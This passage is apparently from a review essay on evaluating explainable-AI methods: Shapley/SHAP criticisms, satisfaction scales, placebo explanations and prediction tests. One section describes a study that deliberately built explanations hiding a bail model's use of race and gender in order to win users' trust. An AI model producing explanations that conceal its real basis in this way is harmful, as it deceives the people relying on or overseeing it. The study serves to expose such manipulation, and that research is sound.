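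So the tests count against methods that give everything to the winner or depend on the order of a tree's questions, but they do little to separate Shapley's rule from ordinary habits of fair division. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2022) had impartial observers divide money among people whose joint earnings depended on who worked with whom. A blend of equal splitting and the Shapley value described the divisions well, and de Clippel and Rozen's 2020 working paper adds that the context may change the blend. In *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, Nizri, Azaria and Hazon note that some Shapley divisions seem unfair to people, and propose breaking a problem into simpler ones whose divisions look fair.

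### From toy models to real ones

The argument from these studies to the value of SHAP has four steps:

1. The participants understood the scoring rules.
2. People who understand a rule divide the credit for its results well.
3. SHAP divides the credit as they did.
4. A method that divides credit well for simple rules will also explain complex models well.

The first step is plausible for rules this short, and the third holds for the most common answers. The second is weaker than it looks, because participants who disagreed about the 60 points could all have known exactly what the tree would output for every patient. They disagreed about how to divide a joint effect, and there may be no fact about the model that settles this.

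Agreement on a convention is still useful, because someone who would have divided the credit the same way is more likely to read the numbers as intended. But they may not learn much from the numbers. The explanation "fever +1, cough +1" matches the intuition of people who already know the original sickness rule, but it would mislead a nurse who saw only the explanation. She would probably expect the score to fall to 1 if the cough cleared up, when it would rise to 5.

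Lundberg and colleagues' 2019 paper has a partial remedy, SHAP interaction values, which separate each input's own effect from the effects of pairs. For this patient, the values are +5 for fever, +5 for cough and −8 for having both. These also add up to 2, and the nurse could work out the whole rule from them. With a hundred inputs, though, there would be 4,950 pairs to read.

The fourth step is the largest. Lundberg and colleagues used small trees because people cannot easily explain most complex models, so nobody can supply a human explanation to compare against for a complex model. Researchers can still ask people which words make a hotel review negative, but the answers describe the review rather than the classifier.

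The two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse because both produce a score for agreement with people. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes an apparent consensus in conceptual work that good explanations overlap with human intuitions. Judging explanations by this overlap is reasonable when the people know the model's rule, but otherwise it rewards explanations for matching what people already believed.

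### Rewarding what people already believe

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People trust and understand models better when the models match their expectations. Herman argues that if those expectations are faulty, an explanation can score well in human evaluation because it shares the fault. Publication makes this worse, because researchers publish and imitate the methods that score well, perhaps without knowing that the scores came from matching participants' expectations.

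She proposes two remedies. One is to build the most faithful explanation first, check it by computation, and only then simplify it for the audience, for example by cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10. The other is to put the user's beliefs into the method openly, as a term that penalises disagreement with them:

C · Σ (y_user(xᵢ) − ŷ_expl(xᵢ))²

Here y_user is the answer the user expects for case xᵢ, ŷ_expl is the answer the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how far the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. Researchers could then at least see how strongly the user's beliefs affected the result. Herman admits that information about each user's beliefs would be expensive to collect and incomplete.

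SHAP can be defended well against the main objection, because its formula was derived from the three properties and contains no term for what people expect. The participants also worked from the true rule, so matching their answers did not mean matching a mistake. The objection about publication is harder to answer, because someone still had to choose which toy problems to test, and the NIPS reviewer thought the choice had helped SHAP.

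Jacovi and Goldberg name Lundberg and Lee's paper as one that conflates plausibility with faithfulness. This is a little harsh, because Lundberg and Lee described their result as consistency with human intuition, which is what they measured. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue more broadly that anyone who understood a model would not need an explanation of it. That argument does apply here, since the participants could judge the explanations only if they already understood the model, and so had no use for them.

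The best reply is that the study works like checking a kitchen scale with a known weight. We already know the answer, but a scale that gets it wrong is broken. DeepLIFT's older rule and the Saabas method arguably failed such a check. Passing is weaker evidence, because a scale that is right at 100 grams may be wrong at 10 kilograms. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, instead of asking whether it is simply faithful or unfaithful. On that view, the studies show that SHAP does well on rules with two or three inputs, but not how well it does elsewhere. The 2019 paper fills part of this gap with 21 computed measures on models trained on medical and artificial data. Many of these measures check how the output changes when the program hides highly scored inputs. They give better evidence about complex models than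 the 33 participants could.

### Credit that answers the wrong question

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept that Shapley values suit models that add up separate effects. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), which is about what anyone would expect.

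Kumar and colleagues give the counterexample of a model that multiplies its inputs, where the inputs are independent and average zero. If any input is unknown, the expected product is zero, so all the inputs get equal credit regardless of their values. With inputs of 2, 3 and 10, the output is 60 and each input gets a credit of 20. They consider this uninformative for someone who wants to know which changes would affect the output most.

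The product behaves like an AND rule, since the whole effect depends on every input being known. In the tests on people, the most common answer for AND rules was also an equal split, so people might well accept equal credit here. That would strengthen the objection, because they would be agreeing with an explanation that left out what they needed.

Kumar and colleagues also show that scores can depend on how the data are recorded. In the example of the tree with the 60-point rise, the hospital's records might list the same cough in two columns. If SHAP treats the columns as separate inputs and accounts for the link between them, fever's score rises from 30 to 33.3 and each cough column gets 13.3, although the tree's outputs have not changed. None of the user studies included duplicate inputs, which are common in real data.

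Other researchers have used proofs to criticize the scores. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input irrelevant if it appears in no minimal rule that guarantees the output, and shows that such inputs can still receive credit. In the disease tree, for example, a patient with a cough and no fever has a risk of 0, which the lack of fever alone guarantees, yet SHAP gives the cough +10 and the missing fever −30. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can even outrank a relevant one. A defender can answer that a cough does raise the expected risk when we don't know whether the patient has a fever, so +10 correctly answers a different question. That seems right, but few people who look at a SHAP chart will know which question it answers. Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby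 also criticize the Shapley properties for this purpose and argue that another method, the lex-cel, can be more suitable for ranking inputs.

Someone who wants a better result from a model faces a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0. A person with x = 1 gets a score of 2, which is 2 above average, so the Shapley value of x is +2. She might reasonably try to raise x further, but 2 is the highest possible score, so any change to x would lower it.

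These objections are mostly to how people use Shapley values, and a careful user could avoid some of the mistakes. Kumar and colleagues also concede that many of their points about human needs apply to other explanation methods. Still, they cite evidence that users are often not careful, including research in which data scientists misread SHAP charts and a test in which SHAP did not measurably help people judge whether predictions were correct.

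In Passi and Jackson's fieldwork with a company's data science team, project managers decided that a model was useful because several highly weighted features in its list of important features matched their business intuition. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use "a lot of complex math" and may find things people don't know. The managers counted the expected features in the model's favor without counting the odd ones against it, so it is hard to see what list would have made them doubt the model.

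## What do people's ratings of explanations measure?

The managers in Passi and Jackson's fieldwork gave their opinions of a feature list unprompted, while researchers running a user study ask for such opinions as ratings. Ratings are good evidence of how an explanation comes across, including how clear it is and how much effort it takes to read. They are poor evidence of whether it describes the model accurately, because people may rate an empty or misleading explanation as highly as an informative one.

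### Scales and choices

The most familiar rating tool is an agreement scale. Participants read a statement, such as "the highlighted words helped me understand the verdict", and mark how far they agree, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Researchers then average the answers to several similar statements. Many researchers write their own scales, which *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's common tools.

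Asking people to choose between explanations avoids the problem that some people give everything a 5. But it only ranks the options, so the preferred explanation may still be bad.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, designed a scale for other researchers to share, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. Participants say how far they agree that the explanation:

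- lets them understand how the system works
- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful for their goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to

*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a user study, used all eight items of the scale. The scale's journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), leaves out the last one.

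Several of these items are about abilities that a researcher could test. Someone might strongly agree that an explanation lets them judge when to trust the system, and then accept every wrong answer it gives. According to the journal version, people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is patchy or flawed. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), participants rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on the model.

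There is little evidence that the scale works. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers, sponsored by the US military's research agency DARPA, whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found an item about irrelevant details confusing, so the researchers dropped it. Average agreement on the items ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across groups of respondents, on an index from −1 to 1, and the researchers cite 0.50 as the usual minimum. This shows that people in the field found the items reasonable, but not that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

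The researchers tested that with eight volunteers, who rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but only marginally significant because there were so few volunteers. The 42.75 average is above the 40-point maximum for eight five-point items, so the volunteers probably used a different version of the scale. Readers could notice the flaws in the bad explanations, so an explanation that is clear, detailed and false would be a harder test.

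Hoffman and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures how closely the answers to different items move together, and it reaches 1 when they move together perfectly. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports a lower but adequate 0.746 for the same scale. A high alpha means that the items measure something in common, which could be a general liking for the explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) weakly suggests this. Its participants rated explanations in 30 scenarios on separate scales for satisfaction, feasibility, completeness, trust and other qualities, and scenarios rated highly on one scale tended to be rated highly on most of the others. Good explanations may be good in every way, or people may form one overall impression and report it several times.

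The best-known alternative, the ten-item System Causability Scale, is no better established. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that the Causability Scale has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine.

### A test with a right answer

Researchers can test whether something makes sense to people without asking for their opinion. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) did this for topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. Each theme, or topic, is a list of words with probabilities. Previously, researchers had usually printed a few good-looking topics in their papers or asserted that the topics were meaningful.

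Chang and colleagues devised the word-intrusion task instead. The program takes the five most probable words from a topic and adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another one. It shuffles the six words, and the participant picks the one that doesn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the topic is a jumble, people can only guess. The score for a topic is the fraction of participants who find the intruder:

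MP = Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω) / S

Here ω is the intruder, iₛ is the word that participant s picked, and S is the number of participants. Eight Mechanical Turk workers did each task. For one topic about politics, seven of the eight (87.5%) picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's most probable words under the model.

The researchers compared three kinds of topic model on *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model usually did best at predicting the words of unseen documents, the standard measure of quality at the time, but its topics did worst in the word-intrusion task. This model looks for topics that tend to occur together, so the intruder sometimes came from a closely related topic and was hard to spot, which may partly explain the result. Still, the standard measure was clearly not a reliable way to find the topics that made most sense to people.

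A participant who wants to please the researchers can rate a jumble of words highly but still won't be able to find the intruder in it. However, the task measures only whether the words make sense together. Suppose someone adapted it to the newsgroup classifier in Ribeiro and colleagues' study, which relied on the word "Posting". Participants would probably pick "Posting" as the intruder in a list of words about atheism, so an explanation that faithfully included it would get a low score.

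### Explanations that contain nothing

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. The idea comes from an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a copying machine. Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider a reason carefully only when something prompts them to, such as being asked for a bigger favor.

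Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with a phone app that recommended meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebos and ten saw real explanations. One placebo read, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real explanation was that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie and nutritional needs.

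| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people in a group, the difference between 8 and 6 means little, but the placebo and real columns are strikingly similar. The app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations and no algorithm, so even the real explanations were fictional, and participants who said they understood how it processed the data had understood only a made-up account.

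The placebos did contain a little information, though. In one, participants read that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That is no reason to believe the claim, but the claim is still information, and the four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. A placebo without such a claim might have had less effect.

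Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger test with 189 US adults, who learned to choose the age at which imaginary people should claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. One group also saw a placebo explanation, such as that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". A second group saw an informative explanation, for example that this person has a long lifespan and should therefore claim late to get larger monthly payments. A third group saw no explanation. All three groups then did ten more cases without help.

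The informative group missed the best age by 2.5 years on average and the placebo group by 3.1, yet the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The group with no explanations missed by 2.9 years, not significantly worse than the informative group, but the informative group earned significantly more in bonuses for accuracy. Satisfaction also did not differ significantly between placebo and informative explanations in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study with chess puzzles by the same researchers.

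The wording of the questions explains some of this. In the Social Security study, two of the three satisfaction statements were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration with it, and unsurprisingly, a more informative sentence didn't make the agent more enjoyable. Three other statements were about whether the explanations had helped. The informative group tended to rate these more favorably, but the study was too small to show either a difference or an equivalence. Specific questions may therefore reveal more than general ones.

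The researchers had also expected placebos to make people more satisfied than no explanation. They found no such effect, although the only rating they could compare was about the practice section as a whole. The evidence that placebos raise ratings is therefore mixed, and weaker than the evidence that general satisfaction ratings fail to distinguish placebos from useful explanations.

### Ease of reading

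People may also rate an explanation highly because it is easy to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) studied the reasoning text of DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes long, rambling chains of thought before it answers. They recruited 100 people in four groups of 25. Each participant saw five questions, each with an answer and some reasoning. The questions were about overlapping events, such as which other employer someone had during a certain job. One group read R1's own text, the second read another language model's summary of that text, and the third read an after-the-fact explanation that the other model had produced from it. The fourth read short, correct reasoning from a rule-based program that named the type of question and the relevant fact.

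| Item, scored from 1 to 5 | R1's own text | Summary | After-the-fact explanation | Assembled by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Participants said the summary helped them understand R1's conclusion more than the original text did, although a summary cannot contain more information about R1's reasoning than the text it summarises. In one sense they were right, since nobody learns much from a text they can't follow. But participants gave the highest score to reasoning assembled by a rule-based program, which was not a record of any language model's thinking.

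Bhambri and colleagues list the item about gaps under "faithfulness", along with one about whether the reasoning is consistent with the facts provided. Both items concern whether the argument is sound, not whether it produced the answer.

The researchers then used the same four kinds of text to train smaller models. R1's own text produced the most accurate answers in all but one of the models, and the rule-based text that people liked best produced the least accurate. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models on wrong reasoning paired with right answers. One small model then answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 53% after training on correct reasoning. How sensible reasoning looks to a reader is evidently a poor guide to how useful it is for training a model.

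### Agreement with what people already believe

People also respond better to explanations that give the reasons they expect. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier that explained its outputs. Participants underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense in human terms, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

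Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that someone could exploit this. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether release on bail is risky. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted.

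Next they wrote three explanations of this model, each a list of if-then rules that imitated its predictions. They measured the imitation by fidelity, which here means only how often the outputs match:

fidelity = 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the share of cases in which E(x) ≠ B(x)

B is the model, E is the explanation and x is a defendant. High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the explanation uses the same inputs as the model. Suppose a loan model rejects people by postcode, and exactly those people have low incomes. An explanation that mentions only income would have perfect fidelity in this sense but still be unfaithful. In the bail data, other facts were related closely enough to race and gender that explanations omitting both matched the model at least about 97% of the time.

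Forty-one of the students took part in the main study. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it".

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Matches the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
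| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the gap between 70% and 88% could be chance, though the gap between 10% and 70% is very unlikely to be. The students' written reasons also suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender.

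The students judged well given what they saw. They nearly always rejected the model when the explanation showed that it used race and gender, but they could not tell when an explanation had left these out. Their answers measure their opinion of the rules they were shown, which is useful only if the model follows those rules. A developer who tested all three explanations and kept the most trusted one would have kept one that left out the model's use of race and gender.

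Lakkaraju and Bastani had to alter an existing explanation method to get this result, and most developers are not trying to fool anyone. But related inputs are common in real data, so an unaltered method could also happen to name the input that seems acceptable. The researchers also let six other students from the same pool question the model, for example about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

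### Preferred heatmaps

Researchers still run preference studies. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) describes a version of SHAP that divides a photograph into shapes, such as circles and elongated regions, and gives each shape a score. Its user study compared the resulting heatmaps, which colour the important parts of a photograph, with those of three other methods, including Grad-CAM, an older method that uses a neural network's internal activity.

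Forty-three people completed 976 trials. In each trial, they first saw one method's heatmap and the photograph with everything hidden except the region that the method rated most important. The visible region was the same size for every method. They were asked "What is this object?" and chose one of four answers or "not sure". Then they saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and chose the one or two that gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation".

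| | Named the object correctly | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | Not reported |

People preferred MorphoSHAP to Grad-CAM by about four to one, but they named the object slightly more often with Grad-CAM. Chance could easily produce that two-point gap with roughly 244 trials per method, so it is fair to conclude that the two did equally well. Prabhakaran and colleagues' test shows only that accuracy differed somewhere among the four methods, which isn't enough to support their conclusion that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the object.

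The preferences are hard to interpret as judgements of accuracy, because participants knew what was in the photograph but not what the classifier had used. They could judge how neatly a heatmap picked out the object, which favours a method built on shapes with clear edges. The instructions encouraged them to judge this way by asking which explanations best helped them understand the class (the kind of object).

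Naming the object is a real test because people can get it wrong, but it probably doesn't test their understanding of the model. Prabhakaran and colleagues call it forward simulation, but participants identified what was in the photograph instead of predicting the model's output. The two answers are the same whenever the classifier is right, and a person can give that answer by recognising a dog's ear, without thinking about the classifier. The important cases are those where the classifier is wrong, or right for a bad reason. If a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, a faithful method would leave only the snow visible. People would then fail to name the wolf, and the method would score lower than one that wrongly highlighted the animal.

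The paper has separate evidence of faithfulness from computed tests that add or remove the highlighted regions. MorphoSHAP did better than Grad-CAM on these tests for all five sets of images. The user study adds evidence that people like the look of MorphoSHAP's heatmaps.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are the natural measure of a participant's own experience. If readers of R1's reasoning rate its mental demand at 4.65 out of 5, they found it demanding, and no test of accuracy would have shown this so directly. The study of counterfactual explanations used a particularly practical scale for complexity, from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as ideal. A designer who gets an average of +1.5 knows to make the explanation simpler.

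People can also say for themselves whether they would use a system. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested an AI system that helps specialists find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Seven of the eight participants said they would use it as it was or with minor changes. This matters because an explanation can't help specialists who won't use the system. All eight also said they completely understood the explanations, but researchers should check that claim with a test.

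Open comments can be more informative than ratings. In Eiband and colleagues' study, eight of the ten people in the placebo group agreed that the scope and content of the explanations were just right, as many as in the group given real explanations. But when the researchers asked about the salad, three people in the placebo group said they had too little information to overrule the mother's preferences. In the other group, five said the salad's advantage over the alternatives seemed too small to matter. The designer of a real app could act on both complaints by showing how much each meal would affect the mother's weight.

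## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Researchers can check people's predictions about a model against its actual outputs, which they can't do with ratings. Explanations have sometimes helped people predict a model's outputs, but the gains have been small or uncertain. These tests are also hard to design, because people can predict well in several ways without understanding the model.

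### One trial of each kind

In a forward simulation trial for the hotel chain's classifier, a participant might study 16 reviews with the classifier's verdicts, then put them away. She then reads a new review, "Lovely pool, but our towels smelled of smoke," and predicts that the classifier will output "negative". If it outputs "positive", her prediction is wrong, even though she read the guest's opinion correctly. Later she studies the same 16 reviews with their important words highlighted, and predicts the verdict on the towel review again. If she noticed that "lovely" was dark green wherever it appeared, she may now correctly predict "positive".

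In a counterfactual simulation trial, a participant sees a model's output for one input and predicts its output for an altered version. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used a sentence from a film review that a classifier had labelled positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." A program changed it to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two," and participants predicted the new label. LIME's explanation of the original gave "funny" and "moment" positive scores and "sucks" a negative one. The altered sentence kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with a word of similar meaning, so the label should have stayed positive, and it did. Participants who saw either LIME's explanation or a similar learned example gave three right answers out of six before seeing it and five out of six afterwards.

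### How to pass without understanding

Some tests show people the answer they are supposed to predict. LIME's output can include its own estimate of the classifier's probability, so someone who reads "91% negative" beside a review can predict "negative" for that review without understanding the classifier. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases the studies had explained to them.

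A participant can also ignore the model and give the correct answer, which matches the model's output whenever the model is right. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier classified 81% of its test reviews correctly.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial run with a model of Boston housing prices, in which participants relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the LIME or SHAP explanation. For the main study, with 46 people, the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This pushes people to use the explanation but makes the task less realistic, since real users know what the features mean. Everyone in the main study saw either LIME or SHAP, so the study cannot show whether either is better than no explanation.

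Letting participants skip questions causes a subtler problem, which affects the best-known early test. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced explanations in the form of rules that nearly guarantee the model's output. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", a certain classifier will almost always call it positive. A rule A is an anchor for the input x if

E[ 1(f(z) = f(x)) | A(z) = 1 ] ≥ τ

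Here f is the model, z is an altered copy of x, and A(z) = 1 means the rule still applies to the copy. The researchers set τ to 0.95, so the output must stay the same for at least 95% of the copies that keep "not" and "bad". The program looks for the qualifying rule that applies to the most inputs.

The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They looked through ten of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. Ribeiro and colleagues told them to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The main score, precision, counted only the cases they answered. In one task, they predicted whether the model would put a person's income above $50,000:

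| | Cases answered | Right when they answered | Right out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | about 44% |
| One LIME explanation | 89.2% | 68.3% | about 61% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | about 43% |
| Two LIME explanations | 78.5% | 89.9% | about 71% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | about 54% |

The last column is the product of the other two and is not in the paper. After seeing one anchor, participants had learned when to say "I don't know", so they made no mistakes, but they got no more cases right than they had without an explanation.

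Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people hardly understand a model if they are often confident and mistaken, and after one LIME explanation participants were wrong about roughly 28% of all cases. But someone can get perfect precision by knowing one very narrow rule and skipping every other case. In each of the study's four tasks, people with one LIME explanation got more cases right than people with one anchor. Which method did better depends on whether a wrong prediction is worse than a missing one.

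The test cases were also a random sample, so participants could score by guessing the true answer rather than the model's. When they predicted the output of a model that forecast who would be re-arrested after prison, 83% of their answers were right before they saw any explanation. They may have learned the pattern from the ten examples or used common sense about reoffending.

### A stricter test

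Hase and Bansal set out to close these loopholes with four safeguards:

- Participants never predicted an output that they had seen explained. In the forward test the explained cases were different ones, and in the counterfactual test the explanation was of the original and the prediction was about the altered version.
- Participants first made their predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, which gave a baseline.
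- The classifier was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half, so guessing the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the altered versions kept the original output.
- Participants had to make a prediction for every case.

They tested LIME, anchors and three other methods. The prototype method is a classifier that gives an input the label of the closest example learned in training. Closeness is exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²), where g(x) is the neural network's numerical summary of the input x and p is that of the example. The explanation shows the closest example and the words or features that made it close. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes, and shows the steps. The composite method combines the other four.

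The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They worked with either census records, from which a classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, or sentences from film reviews. The researchers excluded two people for failing a screening test and one for finishing suspiciously fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with different data and a different method, so there were 39 tests in total, in which participants made 2,166 predictions.

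The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations:

| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
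| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

The first two columns of results group the predictions by type of data, and the last two group the same predictions by type of test. Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant at the .05 level: LIME on census records (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). The composite did not clearly help, although participants rated it among the best explanations.

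The other effects are unclear and may not be zero. Anchors, for example, raised accuracy on census records by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +14.

The two significant results are weaker evidence than they would be if each came from a single planned test, because each way of grouping the data involves ten tests. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .005, and neither result passes. The correction is strict, so LIME and prototypes may well have helped, but someone would need to repeat the experiment to be confident. Hase and Bansal also conclude that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual prediction on census records, but their test pooled the two.

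Another possible problem is that each person made dozens of predictions. Someone who is good at the task will do well on many cases, so 179 predictions from a few people carry less information than 179 predictions from different people. The researchers accounted for this with a block bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times and measuring how much the result varies. They resampled people and test items rather than single predictions. But each combination of method and data had only about four tests on average, and a bootstrap that draws from so few people tends to underestimate the uncertainty.

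Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants had also seen the test cases before and had studied the examples twice. Having another group repeat the test without explanations would have shown how much this practice helped. Practice probably had little effect, since several changes were close to zero or negative.

One item shows how explanations can fail. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. It labelled the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," negative. After seeing explanations, people made only 7 correct predictions out of 13. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", which no longer appeared, so the rule did not apply to the new sentence. LIME listed five words, including the three that had changed, but their scores were all below 0.04, so people had little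 reason to expect those changes to matter. The altered sentence also barely makes sense in English. The researchers wanted to cover every kind of input a model might receive, but users may care more about sentences that people would write.

### Predicting a language model's answers

Language models' written explanations often contain general claims that a reader can apply to new questions. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and gives as its reason that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the second answer is correct.

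In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found real cases like this. GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When the researchers then asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no.

For the main experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and explained their answers. Language models wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test then read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and decided which answer to each follow-up question they implied, if any. The researchers discarded questions for which nothing followed and calculated

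precision = (1/|C\*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

where C\* is the set of remaining questions, h(x′) is the answer the worker inferred, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. They also measured an explanation's generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions in C\*. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork", because it has implications for more varied questions.

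Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Chain-of-thought reasoning was no better than explanations written after the answer, which surprised the researchers because only the chain-of-thought reasoning could have influenced the answer. An explanation's precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found it. In a separate task about which of two replies people would prefer, human workers agreed so little that the researchers used GPT-4 to make the predictions.

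These figures do not show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. A worker might correctly predict the model's answer about pork belly just from its answer about the sandwich. Discarding unanswerable questions, about two-fifths of the total, also has the same effect as allowing "I don't know". The explanations did matter in one check, where precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made the models argue for the answer they had not chosen.

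Nobody can predict a whole news summary word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points, such as "include the key event", and had people check whether each point held for a summary of another article. Between 81% and 89% of the points held, compared with only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. Because people could see the outputs they were checking, these figures measure how consistently the model followed its explanations more than how well people could predict its outputs.

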